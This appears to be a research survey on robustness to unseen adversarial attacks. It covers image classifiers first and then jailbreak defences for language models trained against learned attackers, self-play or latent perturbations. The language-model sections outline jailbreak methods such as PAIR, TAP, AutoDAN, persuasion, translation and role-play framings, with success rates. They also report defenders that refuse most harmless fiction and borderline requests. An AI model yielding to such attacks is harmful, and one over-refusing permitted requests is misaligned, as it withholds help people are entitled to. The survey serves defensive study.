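Robustness across a range of budgets is a separate research problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) surveys earlier approaches and reports that new training objectives improve only marginally on standard adversarial training, while larger networks and ensembles need too much computation for practical use.

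### Guarantees for several norms

The accuracies above are only upper limits. Certified training aims for a proof that no permitted attack can succeed. A common method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range of possible outputs at every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, the answer can't change.

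*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) adapts this idea to several norms in a framework called CURE. Its simpler versions combine the certified L-infinity and L2 losses by adding them, taking the larger one, or using a different norm for each half of a batch. CURE-Scratch adds RAMP's two techniques, but uses the calculated ranges where RAMP uses the network's outputs on attacked inputs. CURE-Finetune applies RAMP's penalty to a network already trained against L-infinity perturbations. None of the versions trains on L1 perturbations.

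On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and only 1 for L1, they measured:

| Training | Clean | Certified L-infinity | Certified L2 | Certified L1 | Certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
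| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The paper's headline improvement of 25.8% on CIFAR-10 is the difference between 29.3% and 3.5%, not an accuracy. The best certified union accuracy comes with the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

These figures aren't comparable to the 44% for max and RAMP, because the L1 budget is a twelfth as large and certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness. A zero in the table means that the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any image, but an attack could still fail on some of them.

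Jiang and colleagues also certified the networks against geometric changes that weren't used in training, including small rotations, shears and changes of scale. Certified accuracy averaged 28.1% after L-infinity training, 32.9% for CURE-Scratch, and 34.9%, the highest, for the simple sum of the two losses. RAMP's techniques improved union accuracy in these experiments but didn't give the best result under unseen changes.

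### Training on changes that people can't see

Perceptual adversarial training tries to avoid listing attacks at all. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the permitted set as all images that look almost the same as the original. Since nobody can ask a person at every training step, they measure similarity with LPIPS:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,$$

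where $\phi$ lists an image's features from every layer of a trained network, scaled so that large layers don't dominate. A warp can change many pixels while leaving these features close to where they were, so an LPIPS budget may permit it even when an Lp budget wouldn't.

PGD is awkward to use here because there is no simple way to project an image back into the permitted set. The training attack instead maximises

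$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x')-\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero within the LPIPS budget $\epsilon$ and grows steadily outside it. Either the classifier itself or a separate, fixed network can measure similarity. If the classifier does, the permitted set changes as it learns.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. The perceptually trained network, which was not trained on any of these attacks, had a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training.

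The five attacks were more familiar to that network than this suggests. In one of the paper's experiments, the perceptual attack succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 or warping attack did, and on others. The paper describes the usual norm-bounded and spatial attacks as nearly contained in the perceptual set. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on a larger set that already includes most of the test perturbations. This is still useful because the defender didn't have to identify the attacks in advance or write code for each one. It wouldn't help in the same way against a visible sticker, which can leave an object recognisable but lies outside the perceptual set.

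### Unseen attacks on both kinds of network

Croce and Hein compared a perceptually trained network with several Lp-trained ones under eight attacks that none of them had trained on. The L0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and the patch and frame attacks alter only a small area or the image's border. The other five come from the work of Kang and colleagues. The "average" and "union" columns cover all eight:

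| Training | Clean | L0 | Frames | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.9% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| L2 | 87.8% | 13.2% | 17.7% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| L1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 21.1% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual | 82.6% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 53.5% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
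| MSD | 81.0% | 36.9% | 31.8% | 34.6% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Max | 80.1% | 35.1% | 32.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that training on several norms helps against other kinds of attack. Max and E-AT nearly double the union accuracy of the best single-norm network. Their clean accuracy is slightly lower, so it can't explain the gain. E-AT still fails on about 84% of the images when the attacker can choose among the eight attacks.

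E-AT's average is 6.5 points higher than perceptual training's. L0 and JPEG attacks account for about four fifths of that difference. E-AT trained on L1 attacks, which are close to L0 attacks because both make large changes to a few values. Perceptual training did far better under fog and slightly better under patches, so the ranking would probably change with a different list of attacks. The perceptually trained network was also a ResNet-50, while the others were WideResNet-28-10s.

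A similar test by Jiang and Singh shows how much the choice of attacks and their settings affect the results. They used six attacks, without patches or frames, and found union accuracies of 19.1% for L-infinity training, 21.9% for E-AT, 24.4% for max and 26.1% for RAMP. The L-infinity network kept 55.5% accuracy under their L0 attack, compared with 7.3% in Croce and Hein's test. RAMP's 26.1% therefore can't be compared directly with the 15.9% that Croce and Hein measured for E-AT. The benefit of multi-norm training is also much smaller in Jiang and Singh's test than in Croce and Hein's.

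### Limiting how far features can move

Variation regularisation also doesn't need a list of future attacks. Dai and colleagues took the variation term from their 2022 bound on unseen losses and added it to the training loss as a penalty. This penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but it compares two altered images with each other rather than an altered image with the original.

A linear score with weights $w$ shows why this might help against one new norm more than another. With an L-infinity budget $\epsilon_\infty$, the largest difference between two scores the attacker can produce is $V=2\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. An L2 attacker can change the score by $\epsilon_2\|w\|_2$, which is at most $\epsilon_2\|w\|_1$. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this upper limit is about $8V$, while the corresponding limit for an L1 attacker is about $191V$. Keeping $V$ small for L-infinity attacks can therefore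 provide a useful limit for L2 attacks but almost none for L1 attacks.

Neither Croce and Hein nor Jiang and Singh included variation regularisation in the comparisons above. The method's underlying bound can't replace a direct comparison, because its estimates can fall below the measured loss.

### Networks that may refuse to answer

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a network to be less confident about attacked images. In use, the network gives no answer when its confidence is too low. The method is meant to lower confidence under unfamiliar attacks too, which is an easier goal than finding the right label for every distorted image.

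Laidlaw and colleagues say the method is robust to unseen perturbations but has to reject some inputs. Croce and Hein add that the network isn't robust unless it can reject inputs, which makes it hard to compare with ordinary adversarial training.

In a made-up example, an attacker alters 100 images, and the network refuses to classify 70, labels 20 correctly and labels 10 wrongly. Its robust accuracy, as defined so far, is 20%. It was right on 67% of the images it classified, and it gave a wrong label to 10% of all the images. Only the first figure is comparable with the tables above. A low rate of wrong labels doesn't by itself show that a network is useful, because a network that refused every image would never give a wrong label.

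The attack also has to change. A PGD attack normally succeeds once the label is wrong, but here the wrong label also needs enough confidence to pass the check. A fair comparison would let every network refuse inputs, with thresholds set so that each rejects the same share of clean images, and would attack the label and the confidence together.

### Updating a network when a new attack appears

A defender can also wait for a new attack and then train on it. Fine-tuning is fast enough for this to be practical. Croce and Hein began with a WideResNet-70-16 trained on L-infinity perturbations and gave it three epochs of further training on CIFAR-10:

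| Further training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| L2 only | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| L1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| L1 and L-infinity (E-AT) | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

Training on L1 alone raised L1 accuracy by 62 points but cut L-infinity accuracy almost in half. Continuing to train on the old attack as well prevented 20 points of that loss, but left L1 accuracy 12 points lower than training on L1 alone did. An update therefore has to include the old attacks or limit the loss of accuracy against them in some other way.

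The problem gets worse with more attack types. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained network on one attack type after another, for three epochs each. Across all pairs of attacks, the total accuracy loss exceeded the total gain. Training on Lp attacks helped against most of the visible distortions they tried, such as fog and snow, but training on most of those distortions reduced Lp robustness. Training on the pixel attack lowered accuracy even under that attack.

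They explain this with an approximate limit on how far the weights can safely move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average loss over an old and a new attack, $\psi$ the angle between $g$ and the new attack's gradient, and $H$ the largest curvature of the average loss. A weight change $\Delta\theta$ on the new attack shouldn't raise the average loss if

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\|g\|\cos\psi}{H}.$$

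If the gradients point the same way, $\cos\psi$ is 1. The safe distance is half as large when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. Training on one attack for several epochs can easily move the weights too far, while with frequent switching, updates on the other attacks can move them back.

Regularised continual robust training, a method from 2025, addresses the same kind of forgetting with a penalty that limits how far an attack can move the network's output scores. The penalty applies in the initial training and in each later update. The reasoning is similar to that behind variation regularisation, in that an attack that barely moves the scores is unlikely to change the label.

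### Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

CAS, the method that Wang, Wei and colleagues compared with the MultiRobustBench leaderboard, is short for Calibrated Adversarial Sampling. It chooses one attack for each batch by estimating which will help most. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Each attack's score has three parts:

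- How quickly the network's loss under that attack has been falling in recent batches that used it.
- How training on it seems to affect the other attacks. If the log of the loss under fog falls by 0.08 after three L2 batches and one snow batch, L2 gets 0.06 of the credit and snow 0.02.
- A bonus for attacks that CAS has rarely chosen, so that its estimates for them don't become outdated.

The experiments use 21 attacks: three Lp attacks, a perceptual attack and 17 visible distortions. Starting from a ResNet-18 trained on one norm, every method had ten epochs of fine-tuning. The averages below are weighted, and on the two CIFAR datasets the three Lp attacks count for half. PCGrad computes the gradients for all 21 attacks at every step and removes the parts that conflict:

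| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% | – |
| Attacks in a fixed order | 51.2% | 27.1% | 53.0% | 2,375 s |
| Random choice | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT's error-based choice | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 2,391 s |
| CAS | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |
| PCGrad | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |

On CIFAR-10, CAS leads E-AT's rule by only 0.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Its lead on SVHN is larger, at 1.4 points. Its practical advantage is speed, since it nearly matches PCGrad in a twentieth of the time. Simply cycling through the attacks worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, so most of the 18-point improvement there comes from including the attacks in training at all.

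CAS had access to all 21 attacks from the start, and the tests used the same 21. The experiment therefore doesn't measure robustness to unseen attacks or simulate a defender who discovers a new attack after deployment.

### Why a known attack is a different problem

Once a defender has an attack's code, adversarial training can search the same set of changes that the attacker will search, so high accuracy means that the network has learned to handle that set. Before the attack is known, the defender has to hope that robustness to other changes will cover it. The L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 had 8.1% accuracy under L1 attacks, and three epochs of L1 training raised this to 70.2%. The network can therefore learn L1 robustness quickly, but a user who faced an L1 attack before that training would have had only 8.1% accuracy.

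*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* made a similar comparison in its CAS experiments, adding the visible distortions to training a few at a time and tracking accuracy under each group. Accuracy under glitch, kaleidoscope and blur rose clearly once training included them, while accuracy under snow, Gabor and JPEG hardly depended on which other attacks were included. A good average over many attacks can include both kinds, so a defender can't tell from the average alone which kind the next attack will be.

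Updating also takes time, because someone has to notice the attack, reproduce it, write a version fast enough for training and check that the older defences still work. Robustness to unseen attacks matters most before the update is ready.

### Are extra heads and learned attackers in these comparisons?

The matched CIFAR-10 table contains no method with an extra head or a trained attacker. Croce and Hein tested Madaan and colleagues' random choice of norms but left their noise generator out of the main comparison. DIAL's L2 and L1 results can't substitute for this missing comparison, because the attacks used to measure them were probably too weak.

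Tests of networks with separate branches against MSD come closest to a direct comparison. The gated network of Liu and colleagues beat MSD, but only in tests with older, weaker L1 attacks. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, Zhang and Wang's mixture of experts had a union accuracy of 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD. Their attack on the router cuts that lead to at most 2.3 points and removes it on CIFAR-100, so the results are weak support for the extra branches.

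The gains suggest that a defender should start with E-AT, which raised ResNet-18's union accuracy by 36 points over L-infinity training without adding parameters or much training time. A second head and the learned attack settings of LAS-AT each gained less than three points under AutoAttack's L-infinity attacks. These tests measure different things, but neither change trains the network on L1 examples. Combining the approaches would be more informative than choosing between them. *S2O* added its weight penalty to RAMP, and researchers could likewise add an auxiliary head or a learned attacker, then test the result at the three usual budgets and under the eight unseen attacks.

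## Do language models trained against a learned attacker resist new attacks?

Training a language model against a learned attacker usually makes it more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, but not reliably safe from them. In the clearest test, this training halved a measure of harmful answers under four kinds of attack that the model hadn't trained on, while training on one fixed attack lowered the measure by only 9%. However, the model trained against the learned attacker also refused more than half of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Newer attackers can still succeed against some published models of this kind more than 90% of the time.

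### The same game with text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. In the text version of the game, an attacker model rewrites a plainly harmful request, a defender model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model scores the answer. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the attacker and defender usually learn by reinforcement learning. The attacker also rewrites some harmless requests to look suspicious, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

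Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (a different group from the one behind the gated networks), write the game as

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where the attacker $A$ writes the prompt $x$, the defender $D$ writes the answer $y$, and the reward $r$ is negative for harmful answers and zero for a plain refusal. They prove that the defender is safe on every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its expected reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the reward below zero, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

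In principle, training against a learned attacker also protects against unseen attacks if the attacker can produce any prompt, training reaches the equilibrium and the judge recognises every harmful answer. None of these conditions is guaranteed in real training.

### What replaces the norm budget

A norm budget keeps an altered picture of a cat recognisable as a cat. For text, researchers instead check that a rewritten request still asks for the same thing, since it may share no words with the original. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to reject rewrites that change the request's meaning, and a KL penalty to keep the attacker's writing close to an ordinary language model's, and therefore readable. Its training method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for making harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.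 If it rewarded the attacker whenever the defender answered badly, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rates each rewrite by multiplying its score for getting past the defender by its score for keeping the original intent. A rewrite with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.09, whereas averaging would give it 0.5.

These rules don't define a set of permitted prompts with a radius, so an unseen attack means a family of prompts, from one method or in one style, that was left out of training. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) counts a method as unseen only if training used none of the strategies drawn from it. A learned attacker may still rediscover those strategies, so a held-out family can be less new to the defender than it appears.

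### A learned attacker compared with one fixed attack

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, starting without any examples of jailbreaks. They then trained a copy of Llama to refuse the attacker's successful rewrites. For comparison, they ran the same defence training on prompts from PAIR, an existing attack in which a language model revises its prompt after each refusal.

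The test used PAIR and four other attacks. TAP explores many revisions as branches of a tree, AutoDAN mutates and recombines prompts, PAP uses persuasion, and the last translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. The StrongREJECT score is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises to 1 as the harmful answer becomes more specific and convincing. These are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests:

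| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues report average reductions of 43.2% for the defender trained against a learned attacker and 28.6% for the one trained against PAIR. But the second average includes PAIR itself. Over the four attacks that were new to both defenders, the average reductions are 51% and 9%. Training against PAIR hardly helped even against TAP, which works similarly to PAIR.

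This is good evidence that training against a learned attacker can protect a model from a wider range of attacks than training against a single fixed attack. It doesn't show that a learned attacker works better than training on a mixture of fixed attacks, which is closer to training an image classifier on several norms.

The learned attacker had converged mostly on fictional and role-play framings, which are also common in other jailbreaks. The result therefore resembles perceptual adversarial training on images, where the training set already included most of the test perturbations. By contrast, image attackers confined to an L-infinity budget can't generate other types of perturbation.

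The defender also learned to refuse most requests set in fiction. It answered all 100 ordinary instructions in one test, but only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. The defender answered only 8% of safe requests set in games or stories. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general answer quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Part of the robustness therefore comes from refusing a whole style of request, and this loss of usefulness is much larger than the usual loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers.

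How the attack is run matters as much here as it does for images. PAIR prompts transferred from another model never succeeded against this defender on a standard benchmark. When PAIR could adapt its prompts to the defender's refusals, the defender refused only 11% of them on requests from the same benchmark, no more than the original model did. The two tests used different judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

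Two more rounds of attack and defence lowered the average score under the five attacks from 0.27 to 0.16 and then 0.12. The XSTest and MT-Bench results come from the first round, so it is unknown whether the later rounds made them worse.

### When attacker and defender learn together

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both roles and learns from each exchange as it happens. Training used 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. X-Teaming spreads its attack over several turns of conversation, and none of the three attacks appeared in training:

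| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.0% → 62.0% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% → 80.0% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% → 66.0% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every figure improves, but X-Teaming still succeeds at least 62% of the time. Needless refusals hardly changed. The 14B model answered 96.3% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 95.6%, and 96.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 99.2%.

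Liu and colleagues also trained the 14B model on a fixed set of attack prompts. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% of the time against the fixed-set model. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training, so this test is fairly close to the training data. On DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. Self-play did clearly better on DAN only in versions without extra training on ordinary conversation, and those versions did much worse on a test of general helpfulness.

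Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compared their own method, AdvGRPO, with two others on Qwen2.5-7B. They took the results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues:

| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
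| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame is the most robust but refuses many more harmless prompts than AdvGRPO does. Self-RedTeam does much worse here than in its own paper, where the same base model reached 22.2% on DAN and answered 96.0% of safe XSTest prompts. Such differences between evaluations are larger than many of the gaps between methods. These benchmarks use fixed prompts, which are easier to resist than an attack that responds to the defender.

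A stronger attacker seems to produce a stronger defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the defender quickly dominated because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Wang and Yu had the same problem with images, so they gave their attacker extra training steps.

### Does the attacker settle on a few styles?

A learned attacker often settles on a few styles of attack, although a changing defender can slow this down. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its prompts. In self-play, where the defender also changes, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, which is still a small part of the 35.

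Image attackers behave similarly when one perturbation fools a classifier on most images. Training does little to push them toward another perturbation until the classifier learns to resist the first.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their co-trained attacker narrowed to a few framings, and they suspect that this is why the defender did poorly on DAN. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choices more random. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

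An attacker that keeps learning can forget strategies that used to work. *DARWIN* (2026) avoids this by storing successful strategies in an explicit list, which grows as the attack continues. Its attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every released defender from two earlier co-training methods, LSA and MAGIC. Robustness to the attacker used in training poorly predicted robustness to a new one, as with Wang and Yu's image classifier.

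### Do larger models generalise better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied attacks with a limit closer to a norm budget. The attacker may add only 10 or 25 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the attack, at a fixed place in the text. They turned Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, for example to detect spam. They then trained these classifiers against GCG, which uses gradients to search for tokens that cause errors, and always placed the tokens at the end of the text.

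Robustness carried over about equally well at every model size to BEAST, a weaker attack that, like GCG, adds tokens at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the GCG tokens to a point 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens were at the beginning, though this test used only one training run.

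At any given model size, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. This advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but the experiments were mostly on classifiers, and chatbots may behave differently.

### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

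Latent adversarial training avoids choosing a prompt style by perturbing the network's internal activations. If $f$ is the first part of the network and $g$ the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Ordinary adversarial training would perturb the input, using $g(f(x_i+\delta_i))$. There is again a budget, but here it limits the change to the activations. Real attackers don't need access to these activations. The hope is that many different prompts cause harm through similar internal changes, so a model that resists those changes would resist all of those prompts.

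In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) first tested latent adversarial training on images, using 18 of the attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues. It improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the ordinary adversarial training runs lowered accuracy under these attacks. The advantage was only about 1% for a text classifier tested on adversarial examples written by people, and they didn't test jailbreaks. They chose the layer partly by its robust performance. If they used the test attacks to measure that, those attacks weren't entirely unseen.

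*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of training made language models more resistant to new attacks. The targeted version searches for activation changes that make the model begin a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite them. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of PAIR fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, and that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. With ordinary refusal training, the rates were 14.3% for PAIR and 3.9% for GCG. The improved model was also trained on perturbations to its input embeddings, so the gains can't be attributed to the latent perturbations alone.

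Results conflict on how often the method makes models refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model still answered 99.8% of them. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The prompts and models differ, but a defence this sensitive to the setup needs a refusal test each time it is applied.

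Later researchers have tried to make the training more varied. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They use a diffusion language model to write varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then perturb the embeddings of those prompts. This resembles adding generated images to PGD training.

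Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, vary the activation changes instead. They learn 512 directions at an early layer and measure the average shift each causes at a later one. These shifts, placed side by side, form a matrix $C$, and the attacker maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This rewards the attacker for finding different ways to change the model's behaviour, because two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

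They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with StrongREJECT scores multiplied by 100. The last column is the share of harmless borderline requests that the model refused:

| Training | GCG | TAP | Translation | Code-style prompts | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4% |
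| Many latent directions | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The first two defences hardly help against code-style prompts, much as generated images hardly helped classifiers against warps. Using many directions helps considerably, and some of the learned directions produce code-like answers. The refusal figures may slightly overstate how well the method performs, because training included other prompts from the same borderline dataset.

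Chen and colleagues found that the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and much better than a single targeted one. They conclude that variety matters more than number. But going from one direction to 64 increases both variety and number, so separating their effects would require a test with 64 similar directions.
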